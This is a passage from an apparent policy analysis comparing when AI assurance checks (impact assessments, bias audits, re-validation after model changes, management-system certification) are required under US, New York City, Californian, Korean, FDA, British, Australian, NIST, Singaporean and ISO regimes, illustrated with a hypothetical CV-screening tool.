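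A pilot can avoid the gate if it is limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies it. The minimum practices then apply only "where practicable", and people who interact with the system should be able to opt out when possible. The memorandum sets no maximum number of people or months. The trial on 200 applicants that would need a published assessment in Canada could therefore go ahead at a US agency without one. For reporting purposes, *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), from the White House budget office (OMB), describes a pilot as already "deployed" in a limited capacity. An agency can thus list a system as deployed to a limited extent while treating it as exempt from the checks due before deployment.

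The chief AI officer may also waive a requirement for a specific system, after finding in writing that compliance would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must reconfirm each waiver every year, reassess it if conditions change significantly, and report it to the budget office within 30 days. A new provision in the Department of Homeland Security's own policy goes further and lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement of the department's directive, including its prohibitions, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). The memorandum's conditions should still bind the department where the memorandum and the policy overlap.

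For a hiring tool, the classification probably matters more than the waivers. In August 2026 the federal personnel office advised agencies that AI used to help evaluate applicants likely falls outside the category that needs extra risk management, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). That may be right for a tool that summarises CVs for someone who reads them all. It is harder to defend for one that ranks 1,000 applicants when staff read only the top 50, because the score is then the main reason the other 950 go no further. Under the memorandum itself, a system can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision.

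### New York City: an audit that lasts a year

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, ties nearly all its requirements to dates. An employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the previous year. Before using the tool, the employer must publish a summary of the latest audit and the tool's "distribution date", which the city's rules define as the day the employer began using it. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days in advance.

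The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool meets that test if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or lets it override other conclusions. Employers initially decide for themselves whether a tool meets the test, so an employer that decides its recruiters give the score only moderate weight may never commission an audit.

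Neither the law nor the rules specify what happens when the supplier changes the tool. Suppose a hospital in the city uses the CV tool, and an auditor completes the audit on 15 January 2027 with data on 1,000 past applicants, 600 men and 400 women. For tools that produce scores, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of its members who score above the median for the whole sample. A group's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. The audit must also cover race and ethnicity, and their combinations with sex, but this example leaves those out.

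On 1 March the supplier retrains the tool on more recent hiring decisions. Over the next three months the hospital receives another 1,000 applications, again from 600 men and 400 women.

| | Audited version | Retrained version |
|---|---|---|
| Men above the median | 312 of 600 (52%) | 336 of 600 (56%) |
| Women above the median | 188 of 400 (47%) | 164 of 400 (41%) |
| Impact ratio for women | 47 ÷ 52 = 0.90 | 41 ÷ 56 = 0.73 |

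The second ratio is below 0.8, the threshold that US federal agencies adopted in 1978 as a rule of thumb for spotting possible discrimination in hiring. New York sets no pass mark, so the hospital could have published 0.73 and carried on without breaking this law. Applicants would at least have seen that figure, but the website still shows 0.90.

If the retrained version counts as the same tool, the hospital still meets every requirement:

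| Requirement | Position after 1 March 2027 |
|---|---|
| Audit no more than a year old | Met until 15 January 2028 |
| Independent auditor | Met |
| Summary of the latest audit on the website | Met, with the January figures |
| Distribution date on the website | Met, and unchanged |
| Ten business days' notice to candidates | Met, if the hospital keeps sending it |

The audit still accurately describes how the old version scored an earlier set of applicants, but it no longer describes the current model, its scoring rates or its impact ratio. At 1,000 applications every three months, the hospital could assess about 3,500 people with the new version before the audit expires.

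The next audit may not reveal the problem either. If the auditor pools 1,000 applicants from each version, and both versions have the same median score, 54% of men and 44% of women score above the median. The ratio is 0.81, just over the rule-of-thumb threshold, although the ratio for the version in use is 0.73. The auditor would have to separate the data by version to see this, and the city's rules don't require that.

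One could instead argue that the retrained model is a different, unaudited tool, which would make every use since 1 March unlawful. The law gives this reading some support, since it links each published audit to the tool "to which such audit applies". But the text does not distinguish between a trivial update and a new tool, so even a trivial update would be illegal until an auditor had examined it, and a supplier that retrains every month would need twelve audits a year.

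A newly retrained version has no record of past use, but it can still be audited before it goes live. The rules allow an auditor to use test data where historical data are insufficient, if an explanation is given. The auditor could run the January applicants' CVs through the new version and compare its scores with the old version's scores for the same people.

### California, Colorado and South Korea

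Under California privacy regulations in force since 1 January 2026, a business must complete a risk assessment before it uses automated technology for significant decisions about people, including hiring. If the processing began before 2026 and continues, the business has until 31 December 2027 to complete the assessment. It must then review the assessment at least every three years and update it after a material change. The rules cover businesses above certain thresholds, so they would not apply to a city council. From 1 January 2027, businesses also have separate duties to notify people about automated decisions and, in some cases, let them opt out.

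A change is material if it creates new negative impacts, makes known ones more likely or more severe, or weakens the safeguards. The business must update its assessment as soon as feasible and within 45 days of the change. This requirement is not a gate, because the business can use the changed system before updating the assessment. If a Californian employer's tool changed on 1 March, the updated assessment would be due by 15 April at the latest, and the employer could use the new version in the meantime.

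California's employment discrimination rules, in force since October 2025, affect timing less directly. They don't require an audit, but a court hearing a discrimination case may consider whether the employer tested for bias, and the rules expressly make the recency of that testing relevant. If an employer's test is eleven months old and the model has since been replaced, the test would meet New York's time limit but still be weak evidence in a California court.

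Colorado's AI Act of 2024 went furthest, but it never took effect. It would have required organisations that use high-risk systems to complete an impact assessment every year, and again within 90 days of an intentional and substantial modification. The legislature first postponed the start from February to June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced the Act with a narrower law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the compulsory impact assessments and concentrates on notices, explanations after an adverse decision and human review. Colorado has changed the duties or the start date every year since the Act passed, so employers would be wise to check the current text before planning around it.

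South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. A company that offers an AI product or service must check in advance whether it is "high-impact", a category that includes hiring and loan screening, and may ask the science ministry to confirm the answer. If it is, the company needs a risk management plan, human oversight and records of its safety measures. The company need only make an effort to assess the product's impact on fundamental rights before supplying it. Public bodies are to give preference to products that have had such an assessment, which gives suppliers a commercial reason to do one early. The Act sets no interval for repeating the assessment and doesn't list changes that would require a new one. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

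### Medical devices: approving the update in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has more developed rules for retraining. Ordinarily, a manufacturer needs a new submission before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. For software that improves with new data, this can mean waiting months for each version or leaving a worse one in use. In December 2022, Congress allowed the agency to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without another submission.

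FDA guidance, finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, recommends that a plan for changes to AI software have three parts. The first describes the specific modifications the manufacturer intends to make. The second, a modification protocol, sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance. The third, an impact assessment, compares the benefits and risks of the changes, including how one change might affect another.

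For software that flags suspected strokes on brain scans, the plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on scans from additional hospitals and release the new version if it detects at least 90% of strokes in a specified test set and raises no more false alarms than the current one. The manufacturer would need a new submission for the software to detect brain tumours as well, because the plan covers only strokes.

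The EU's exemption for planned changes works on the same principle, but the supplier of a CV tool writes and approves its own plan. The FDA, by contrast, reviews a manufacturer's plan before the device goes on sale and can refuse one that is too vague. It recommends that the plan contain a limited number of specific modifications, each of which the manufacturer can verify and validate.

The manufacturer still decides for each update whether it has followed the plan. It keeps the evidence in its quality system, where an FDA inspector may examine it later. A fixed test set can also become less representative as hospitals buy new scanners or treat different patients, so an update may pass every agreed test and perform worse in practice. A good plan specifies how the manufacturer will refresh the test data, but changing the plan generally requires the FDA's agreement.

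### Who decides that a change matters

Colorado is absent from the comparison below because its new law requires no impact assessment.

| Rule | Gate | Cadence | Trigger for reassessment | Who first judges the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | Impact assessment before production; peer review from Level II | Set by the department | Change in functionality or scope | Department |
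| US memorandum M-25-21 | Testing and impact assessment before deployment | Set by the agency | Significant modification | Agency |
| New York City | Bias audit before use | One year | None | No one |
| California privacy rules | Risk assessment before processing | Three years | Material change | Business |
| South Korea | Check for high-impact status; impact assessment encouraged | None | None specified | No one |
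| FDA change control plans | FDA authorisation before sale | Set in the plan, if at all | Significant change outside the plan | Manufacturer |

The hospital's retraining in March would get different treatment under these methods. A Canadian department could argue that no new assessment was due because the tool still ranked CVs, so its analytical capabilities had not changed. Under the American memorandum, if the tool counted as high-impact, the fall from 0.90 to 0.73 would almost certainly be a significant modification, because it makes the January audit misleading. The fall would also be material under California's definition, because unfair rejection of women has become more likely.

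However, the hospital knows about the fall only if someone has calculated the new ratio. When a change's effects determine whether a new test is due, someone has to test the system to find out. An organisation that doesn't measure the effects can sincerely report that it knows of no significant modification. Canada's examples partly avoid this problem, because anyone can see that a tool now serves a different population, but they are weakest on retraining, whose effects can't be seen without measurement. New York's rule avoids the problem entirely because it ignores changes, but it therefore allows cases like the 3,500 applicants assessed on the basis of an outdated audit.

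The FDA's method deals with it best, because a good protocol requires the same tests for every planned update, even when the manufacturer expects no change in the results. It also takes the most work to run, since a regulator has to read each plan in advance. A city could adopt the repeat testing without the approval process by requiring suppliers to rerun the impact-ratio calculation on a stored set of applications before each release, and requiring a full independent audit only when the ratio moves by more than a stated amount. Repeat testing of this kind would probably have exposed the hospital's problem in February.

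## What national assurance guidance says about timing

Britain leaves most AI regulation to the authorities in each sector. A British council that buys the CV tool must comply with data protection and equality law, but it has to rely on guidance for the order of most other checks. That guidance comes from several parts of government and ranges from a single table to detailed rules on what to do when a supplier changes its model. Australia has made some of the timing compulsory for its federal agencies.

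### Britain's table of techniques

DSIT published its portfolio of assurance techniques in June 2023. It includes a table that sets nine techniques against the seven stages of the lifecycle:

| Technique | Scoping | Data gathering | Design | Development | Deployment | Live operation | Retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| Compliance audit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
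| Certification | | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| Bias audit | | | | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| Conformity assessment | | | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| Impact evaluation | | | | | | Yes | Yes |
| Formal verification | | | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| Performance testing | | | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| Other ongoing testing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

DSIT's table sets nine assurance techniques against seven lifecycle stages and marks 42 of the 63 combinations. Live operation has all nine techniques, while scoping and retirement have three each. Compliance audits and "other ongoing testing" appear at every stage, and impact evaluation appears only in live operation and at retirement.

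Some of the blanks in the table are informative. A tester, for example, needs at least a design before measuring performance. The marks are less helpful, because they show only when a technique can be used. A council that ran its first bias audit after a year of live scoring would fit the table as well as one that ran it before signing the contract. The six marks for impact assessment could mean one assessment at any of six stages or one that the council revisits at each stage. The table also doesn't show which techniques a council needs and which it could reasonably skip.

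Several cells in DSIT's table are hard to reconcile with its own definitions. For example, DSIT defines conformity assessment as taking place before a product enters the market, yet the table marks it as applying during live operation. Perhaps DSIT had in mind a supplier that releases a new version while customers are still using the old one, or an assessor that keeps checking a product after it is first certified, although those later checks fall outside the definition.

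DSIT places the start of certification at data gathering, one stage before conformity assessment, although it lists certification as part of conformity assessment. At that point the supplier of the CV tool has no product to certify. The supplier could hold a certificate for its management system or staff, since DSIT's definition also covers organisations and individuals, but a buyer could easily mistake that for evidence about the tool.

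The blank that matters most in practice is for bias audits at data gathering. DSIT's definition of a bias audit includes unfair bias in the input data, but DSIT first marks bias audits at development. Suppose the supplier trains its model on ten years of hiring decisions in which managers rejected most applicants who had taken career breaks. An auditor could find that pattern in the records before training, when the supplier could still choose different data. By the development stage, the supplier may already have paid to train a model on those records. "Other ongoing testing" might cover the gap, but it is the only one of the nine techniques that DSIT doesn't define.

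There are good arguments against setting dates in voluntary guidance for every sector. Banks and hospitals have different regulators, and the government deliberately left those regulators to work out what its AI principles mean in their fields. Developers also move back and forth between stages, so a strict sequence might no longer fit after the first redesign. These arguments are weaker against showing the dependencies that hold in every sector, such as the need for criteria before an audit or a baseline before an evaluation. DSIT could have listed these in a column headed "needs first" without telling any bank or hospital when to act.

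### Six companies, six moments

The UK government's introductory guide of February 2024 has no timetable either, but the timing of activities in its worked cases is fairly definite. An online education platform assesses risks while still exploring whether to use AI to personalise its videos. A waste company adapts a public questionnaire during planning and carries out its impact assessment before deploying a sorting system. A manufacturer starts with a compliance audit because it plans to sell a new product abroad. The bias audit of a recruitment model and the bank's formal verification, both described earlier, need an existing model.

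Together, the cases suggest that risk assessment comes first, followed by impact assessment and then audit or verification of the finished system. But each case concerns a different company, so the guide never shows one organisation combining the activities or using the result of one in the next. The waste company's case ends when the company publishes its forecast and planned remedies, with no later check on whether the forecast was right.

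The guide also doesn't say whether the recruiting company's model has already screened real applicants when the audit begins, which is the point that matters most to them. The bank waits for its verification, but the recruiting company "is using" its model to sift candidates when the auditor arrives. If it has screened real applicants, the audit can improve the next campaign, but somebody would have to decide whether to reconsider the people the model rejected in this one.

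### A profession first

The UK government's September 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance deals mainly with who should provide assurance rather than when. DSIT considered three ways to improve the quality of assurance firms: certifying or registering individual practitioners, certifying the firms' processes, and accrediting the firms. It chose to start with individuals. The roadmap doesn't cover certification of AI products, so it gives no guidance on when the supplier of the CV tool should seek a certificate or how long one should last.

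DSIT postpones process certification partly because it considers certification static, which would make it harder for firms to change their methods as good practice develops. It also cites a 2021 survey which found that approval under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, took six months to a year on average. With a delay that long, an audit firm could receive a certificate for its way of testing language models after better tests had appeared.

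In June 2026 DSIT set up a consortium to build the AI assurance profession, chaired by BCS, the British professional body for computing. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), a notice from the technology trade association techUK, describes the consortium's first-year mandate. According to BCS, the consortium is to produce a skills framework, a voluntary code of ethics with a registration process, requirements on access to information, and recommendations on data standards and the future of the profession. None of these outputs is meant to set when an assessor should start work or when a finding should expire. In September, techUK's *One year on* (2026) described the code, the skills framework and the work on information access as still under way.

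The work on information access could still affect timing. DSIT's roadmap lists the steps a company takes to update or repair a system after deployment among the things an assurance provider may need to know about. If clients had to report every update, an auditor could tell whether last year's audit still described the system in use, which wouldn't be possible if clients only had to hand over information at the start of an audit.

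### More specific advice for public services

The Cross-Government Testing Community, a group of people who test software inside the British government, has been more specific. Its *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* is a framework for the whole public sector, released in beta in June 2025, according to *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025), a post on the blog of the Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO). The community uses "testing" for checks on the whole system and "evaluation" for checks on the model inside it, so its evaluations are largely unrelated to the impact evaluations discussed earlier.

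In this framework, each phase produces something that a later one needs:

- In planning, the team classifies the risk and writes down target values, such as a maximum error rate.
- Checks on the data usually end with an "OK to proceed" for training.
- Before release, testers compare the system with the planned targets and recommend deployment, deployment with conditions, or more work.
- An operational test checks, among other things, whether staff can override the system and shut it down.
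- A governance body approves the launch and keeps a record of its decision.

If the council followed this sequence, it would set the largest acceptable gap between men's and women's scores before seeing any scores. Under the framework, teams should retest whenever the data, the model or the processing around it changes, and a change should go through sign-off again. It gives intervals only as examples, such as rerunning old tests quarterly and holding a yearly audit. For high-risk systems, testing before deployment may include an external audit. The framework is voluntary, and departments may adapt it.

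CDDO's *AI Assurance Questionnaire (v4.3)*, which builds on the Home Office's approach, concentrates much more on the early stages. It has 146 questions:

| Stage | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and design | 87 | 60% |
| Development | 20 | 14% |
| Testing | 17 | 12% |
| Deployment | 11 | 8% |
| Monitoring and maintenance | 11 | 8% |

Only 47 of the questions apply to every system. Another 95 are for high-risk systems and four are for generative AI. CDDO considers the concentration on planning normal for a framework meant to be used upfront, but suggests checking whether monitoring gets enough attention. The counts show when reviewers have the most opportunities to object, but they are a poor measure of effort, since a question about monitoring accuracy may take ten minutes to answer and years to act on. The eight questions on bias and fairness fall in three of the five stages,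 so the other two have no questions on the subject.

A buyer faces a further difficulty because the supplier has already finished its own planning. The council can explain why it wants the tool, but it can answer many of the questions about data and design only by passing on what the supplier tells it.

### What to do when the model changes

The most detailed British rules on repeating assurance are in CDDO's *UK Public Sector · Reference Operating Model* (May 2026). It sets out four phases for a service: a pilot, a "managed beta" with a limited number of users, a beta with real users and data, and live operation. Each phase ends with a decision to proceed, fix problems or stop, and CDDO warns teams not to treat a successful pilot as proof that a service is ready to go live.

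The depth of the checks depends on a risk tier from R1 (low) to R4 (critical). The tier also determines what a team must do after a change:

| Change | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New prompt or settings | Peer review and a record | Peer review and a rerun of old tests | Approval by a change board; release to a few users first | As R3, outside any freeze on changes, with a rehearsed return to the old version |
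| Retraining | Comparison with the baseline | Rerun of the evaluation | Full re-evaluation and expert review | Independent re-validation, with provision for external audit |
| New model from a supplier | Notice to the owner | Rerun of old tests and a comparison of bias | Pause, revalidate and update the public record | Halt until revalidation and senior sign-off |

The CV tool would probably belong in R3, which covers eligibility and triage, although one could argue for R4 because hiring decisions have legal consequences. At R3, if the supplier switched to a new language model, the council would have to stop using the scores until it had revalidated them. CDDO also gives default thresholds for that check. At R3, accuracy may differ by no more than five percentage points between protected groups, and a service that falls below the lower threshold must pause.

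That directly addresses the problem of the New York hospital's outdated audit. CDDO also rules out "silent updates" at every tier, but the council would still depend on its supplier to report updates.

CDDO is less clear about routine re-certification. It mentions quarterly re-certification only for R4 when describing the tiers, but expects it for R3 too when listing the evidence for live services. Depending on which passage applies, the CV tool would have four scheduled reviews a year or none. The document's status is also uncertain. CDDO calls some commitments mandatory for the whole public sector but labels the model a "reference release", so it is safer to read "mandatory" as a condition of following the model than as a legal duty.

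### Australia: reviews between phases

Under Australia's 2024 national framework, as presented by the Department of Finance, governments should manage risks throughout the lifecycle, "including reviews at transitions between lifecycle phases". The framework uses the OECD's four phases from 2019, so a project that goes through them in order without repeating any has three such reviews, after building, after validation and after deployment.

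The framework is easier to apply than a table of techniques because a project team usually knows when it is moving from one phase to the next. But a system can remain in operation for ten years without another transition, and during that time the framework relies on re-evaluating risks after a "significant change", which it doesn't define. It is also unclear whether a supplier that rebuilds and revalidates its model every month, and so passes through the early transitions twelve times a year, needs a full review at each one.

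The framework also recommends that governments consider internal or external review bodies for high-risk settings, but it doesn't specify in which phase these bodies should become involved.

### The federal policy

On 1 December 2025, the Digital Transformation Agency, which sets technology policy for the Australian government, published an updated AI policy with firmer rules for federal agencies. Agencies must begin assessing new uses of AI by 15 December 2026 and deal with existing ones by 30 April 2027. The sequence below comes from the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment* and *AI impact assessment tool*.

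| Point | What the agency does |
|---|---|
| Design, while developing requirements | Decides whether the policy covers the use; if so, starts an impact assessment |
| After the first four of twelve sections | May stop there if every inherent risk is low; otherwise completes the rest |
| Before deployment | Finalises the assessment and applies the agreed remedies |
| In use | Monitors and evaluates regularly |
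| Material change in scope, usage or operation | Re-validates the assessment; seeks fresh approval if the answers change |
| At least every 12 months, for high-risk uses | Reviews the use and reports to a board or senior executive |

An agency that bought the CV tool would be covered, because the tool is designed to use personal data. The threshold in the fourth section includes the risk of unfair discrimination, and an officer would have trouble defending a "low" rating for software that ranks job applicants. The assessment would therefore probably cover all twelve sections.

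An assessment that starts at design and finishes before deployment can influence the project and still take account of the finished system, much as Canada's two rounds do. The Australian process uses one document for the whole period. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) advises officers to revise their answers as new information arrives, and recommends leaving the question on human rights until they have completed the earlier sections.

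The guidance is flexible about testing. An officer should report any concerns from test results. If nobody has tested the system yet, the officer may instead outline what a test plan should contain. That is sensible for a first draft, but the section on testing does not require results in the final version, so an approving officer who wants them should ask for them. Agencies may also skip a pilot if they explain why.

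The guidance is also weak on supplier changes. Agencies must re-validate after a material change in scope, usage or operation, but the guidance says only that they "should" monitor changes they didn't initiate, such as a vendor's, and "could" ask vendors for information through their contracts. An agency with no such clause might never learn of a change that requires re-validation. The annual review might reveal the change for a high-risk use, but a medium-risk use has no fixed review date unless the agency sets one.

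The assessment can be entirely internal. One official completes it and another approves it. The guidance encourages them to consult experts, including external ones, but doesn't require it.

### The Australian technical standard

A separate technical standard covers the engineering work. Its 148 criteria range from finding out whether AI is needed to shutting the system down. To meet the standard, agencies must satisfy the criteria marked "required" (Digital Transformation Agency, 2025). For experiments and pilots, the whole standard is only guidance. A small trial could therefore affect real people before the required tests are done, much as a pilot can under the American federal rules.

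In the Digital Transformation Agency's list, 90 of the criteria are required and 58 recommended. They are spread more evenly over the lifecycle than the British questions:

| Stage | Required | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Whole lifecycle | 14 | 12 |
| Design | 13 | 4 |
| Data | 9 | 18 |
| Train | 15 | 5 |
| Evaluate | 15 | 4 |
| Integrate | 0 | 3 |
| Deploy | 3 | 8 |
| Monitor | 14 | 4 |
| Decommission | 7 | 0 |

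Some of the criteria depend on earlier ones. Agencies choose metrics during design, then test and monitor the system against those "pre-defined" metrics. They must also measure how representative their data are and manage bias in them before evaluating the trained model for bias. This fills the gap in DSIT's table. Before switching off a system, they must analyse the impact of withdrawing it. For the CV tool, that might mean checking whether the council still had enough staff to read applications.

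The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 38* requires agencies to test periodically after deployment but does not specify how often. It recommends, but does not require, regression testing, which checks whether a change has broken something that used to work, and adversarial testing, in which testers try to break the system's security and privacy measures.

The standard requires agencies to make their systems auditable from end to end, but none of its criteria requires them to use an outside assessor.

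On 4 June 2026, the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced an addendum for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The addendum sets a clearer checkpoint by requiring agencies to confirm the quality, governance and security of the data before they go beyond early design or experiments. These checks should reflect how much autonomy the agent will have. The checkpoint comes early because an agent can act on bad data before anyone reads its output.

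### NIST and Singapore

The best-known American guidance is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Unlike the memorandum for federal agencies, it is voluntary and open to any organisation. NIST spreads testing, evaluation, verification and validation over the lifecycle and describes a different task at each stage:

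| Stage | Main testing tasks |
|---|---|
| Design, planning and data | Check assumptions about the design, the data and the measurements against the intended use |
| Development | Validate and assess the model |
| Deployment | Validate the whole system in its setting, including user experience and legal compliance |
| Operation | Monitor, retest and recalibrate; track incidents and unexpected effects |

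This is more useful than a row of identical marks. For the CV tool, testing during design might mean asking whether past hiring decisions are a sensible measure of a good applicant. Testing in operation would mean checking whether the scores still make sense for this year's vacancies. A supplier that had done only one of these could truthfully say it had tested the tool, but a buyer could use the table to see what was missing.

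NIST's framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST expects most users to put governance in place and then map the system's context before measuring or managing its risks, but it allows other sequences. Mapping should provide enough information for an initial decision on whether to go ahead, and organisations make this decision again under "manage". Organisations decide how often to review. Regular assessments should involve independent assessors, internal experts who weren't front-line developers of the system, or both.

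Singapore provides a testing tool more than a schedule for assessment. The government launched AI Verify in 2022 and made it open source in 2023. It combines technical tests of fairness, explainability and robustness with checks on a company's processes. The technical tests need a trained model and test data, so they can't be run in the early stages, while the process checks can use records from the whole lifecycle. Companies can run AI Verify on their own systems and decide when to repeat it. The resulting report describes the version tested, so a buyer has to check whether that version is still the one on sale.

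Singapore's later guidance gives more attention to outside testers and finished applications. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024) supports third-party testing and compares it with financial auditing, but doesn't specify when it should happen. In 2025 the government also consulted on a starter kit for testing applications built on language models. Application testing suits the CV tool, because a test of the underlying model can't show how the supplier's scoring works. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation launched an assurance pilot the same year, which belongs with the evidence on practice.

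### Who specifies what

| Guidance | Order | Repetition | When an outsider enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT's table | None | No trigger or interval | Not specified |
| Cross-Government Testing Community | Outputs of one phase feed the next; approval before launch | After changes; intervals only as examples | Possibly before a high-risk deployment |
| CDDO's reference model | Four phases, each ending in a decision | By type of change and risk tier; quarterly at R4, perhaps R3 | External audit at R4 |
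| Australia's 2024 framework | Reviews between phases | After significant change | Optional in high-risk settings; no stage given |
| Australia's federal policy | Starts at design, ends before deployment | After material change; yearly if high-risk | Not required |
| Australia's technical standard | Metrics first, then tests against them | Periodic, with no interval | Not required |
| NIST's framework | A usual order, but not a fixed one | Organisation decides | Independent assessor or uninvolved colleague |
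| Singapore's AI Verify | Technical tests need a trained model | Company decides | Optional |

The guidance is most specific when it is written for people who run public services, and least specific when it is written for the whole economy. This partly supports the defence of DSIT's table, since intervals and thresholds are easier to set for a narrower audience. But the testing community's framework covers everything from simple rule-based software to autonomous agents and still shows what each phase needs from the one before. Broad scope can therefore explain the missing dates in DSIT's table better than the missing dependencies between phases.

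Only Australia's federal policy and CDDO's model set minimum intervals for repeating assurance, and both do so only for higher risks. Most of the others rely on someone judging a change significant. This raises the same difficulty as the Canadian and American rules, because an organisation may need to test the system to learn whether it has to test it. CDDO's model avoids this by using the type of change as the trigger. For example, a new model from a supplier leads to a pause at R3 whether or not anyone expects the scores to change.

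The timing of external review gets the least attention. CDDO requires an external audit only at R4, and the testing community mentions one as a possibility before high-risk deployments. A council that placed the CV tool in R3 could therefore follow the British guidance from first plan to retirement without anyone independent of the council and its supplier examining the tool.

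## What standards and certificates add

Certification involves an outside assessor, which most national guidance leaves optional. One such certificate is based on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. The standard covers how an organisation manages AI, so the supplier of the CV tool could earn the certificate without any outsider testing the tool.

### An organisation's certificate and a product's

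A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to pursue its aims. The supplier's might include a rule that a second engineer must approve the bias test before anyone releases a new version of the CV tool. An auditor of the management system checks that the supplier has suitable rules, follows them and corrects lapses. A product certifier would examine the tool itself and decide, for example, whether the gap between men's and women's scores stays below a required limit. Management system certifiers work under ISO/IEC 17021-1, and product certifiers work under ISO/IEC 17065.

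The UK government's introductory guide lists ISO/IEC 42001 as a process and management standard. In the guide's example of a bias audit, such standards cover the organisation's procedures, while product standards cover how much bias is acceptable. However, the guide lists the same two documents under product standards as under methods of measuring bias. A product certifier in 2024 would therefore have found advice on measuring the gap between groups, but probably no agreed limit to certify against.

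A product certificate covers a specific product, so a buyer can ask which version the certifier examined. A management system continues as the supplier introduces and withdraws products. Its certificate runs from the date of the certifier's decision, and the timing of later audits follows from that date, regardless of product releases. A supplier certified in June 2027 could start developing a new tool in 2028 and sell it in 2029 under the same certificate, as long as the certificate's scope covers that kind of product.

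According to IEC (2025), certification is open to organisations that provide, develop or use AI systems, so the council could seek its own certificate for how it manages the tools it buys.

### From application to recertification

Standards Malaysia's *MS ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015* (2017), a national edition identical to the international one, sets out the rules for certifying any management system. A certification cycle usually lasts three years, although an industry's scheme may set a different length.

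| Step | What the certifier does | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 audit | Reviews documents and judges whether the client is ready | Early enough for the client to resolve concerns before stage 2 |
| Stage 2 audit | Visits the client and examines whether the system works in practice | After stage 1 |
| Decision | Has people who took no part in the audit decide | Starts the three-year cycle |
| First surveillance audit | Audits part of the system | Within 12 months of the decision |
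| Second surveillance audit | Audits part of the system | In the second year |
| Recertification audit | Audits the whole system | In the third year, before the certificate expires |

In stage 1, the auditors also check that the supplier is planning and carrying out its own internal audits and management reviews. In stage 2, they interview staff, watch them work and read their records. If the supplier wrote its release procedure last week and has never used it, the auditors would have little to examine in stage 2, and the certifier may postpone that stage.

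A major nonconformity is a failing that affects the system's ability to achieve its intended results, as when engineers regularly release versions without the bias test. The certifier must verify that the supplier has corrected it before granting the certificate. If the certifier can't verify this within six months, it must repeat stage 2. For a minor failing, such as one missing signature, an acceptable plan to correct it is enough. The auditors must not recommend specific solutions, which avoids the conflict that arose when the bias auditor in the UK government's example helped to correct the model.

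Each surveillance audit must cover internal audits, complaints, corrections of earlier failings and any changes. If the certifier can't complete recertification before the expiry date, the certificate lapses. The certifier can restore it within six months by finishing the outstanding work, but after that the certifier must repeat at least the stage 2 audit.

Certifiers have little freedom to stretch these intervals. In *Question 37.12 ISO 17021-1:2015, clause 9.1.3* (2019), European Accreditation, the association of Europe's national accreditation bodies, addresses a recertification audit that slips from 1 December to 15 January. The standard requires an audit in every calendar year, so the certifier must treat the delay as exceptional and may have to suspend the certificate in the meantime. The certifier also can't postpone the audit already planned for the new year to the year after.

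European Accreditation (2026) also rejected one-year certificates, which some certifiers had issued to make sure clients paid for the next audit. The certificate must show the three-year cycle. A supplier could therefore show the council a certificate that runs until 2030 even if the certifier had suspended it in 2028. Certifiers must normally disclose a certificate's current status on request, so the council should ask the certifier.

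ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets additional requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. It supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1 (ISO, 2025). It keeps the sequence of initial audit, surveillance and recertification, but adds requirements for auditors' technical competence and a binding annex on audit time (ISO, 2025).

### Thirty-six releases and three audits

Suppose the supplier releases a new version of the CV tool on the first of every month, and the certifier grants a certificate on 30 June 2027. By the time the certificate expires at the end of June 2030, the supplier has released 36 more versions.

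| Audit | Date | Releases since the previous audit |
|---|---|---|
| First surveillance | Mid-May 2028 | 1 to 11 |
| Second surveillance | Mid-May 2029 | 12 to 23 |
| Recertification | Mid-April 2030 | 24 to 34 |
| None before expiry | | 35 and 36 |

The initial audit came before the first of these releases, so the cycle contains three scheduled audits, or one for every twelve releases. The audits can also be unevenly spaced. Surveillance audits in mid-January 2028 and mid-June 2029 would both fall in the right years, but 17 releases would come between them.

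Auditors examine only a sample of the available information, and they must include a disclaimer about this in their report. They don't approve the version in use, even on the day of the audit. Suppose that in May 2029 they pick three of the twelve latest release records at random. If the supplier skipped the bias test for one of the twelve releases, the auditors have a 25% chance of picking that release. If it skipped the test for four, they have about a 75% chance of picking at least one of them. This kind of audit is therefore much better at detecting repeated lapses than a single one, which can still affect a month of applicants.

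A complete record wouldn't show that the release was fair either. The auditors compare the supplier's work with ISO/IEC 42001 and with the supplier's own documented processes. If those processes allow any release with an impact ratio for women of at least 0.7, the supplier could complete every test and signature and still release a version with the New York hospital's ratio of 0.73. The auditors might question the limit, but ISO/IEC 17021-1 doesn't require them to calculate the ratio themselves.

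### Changes between audits

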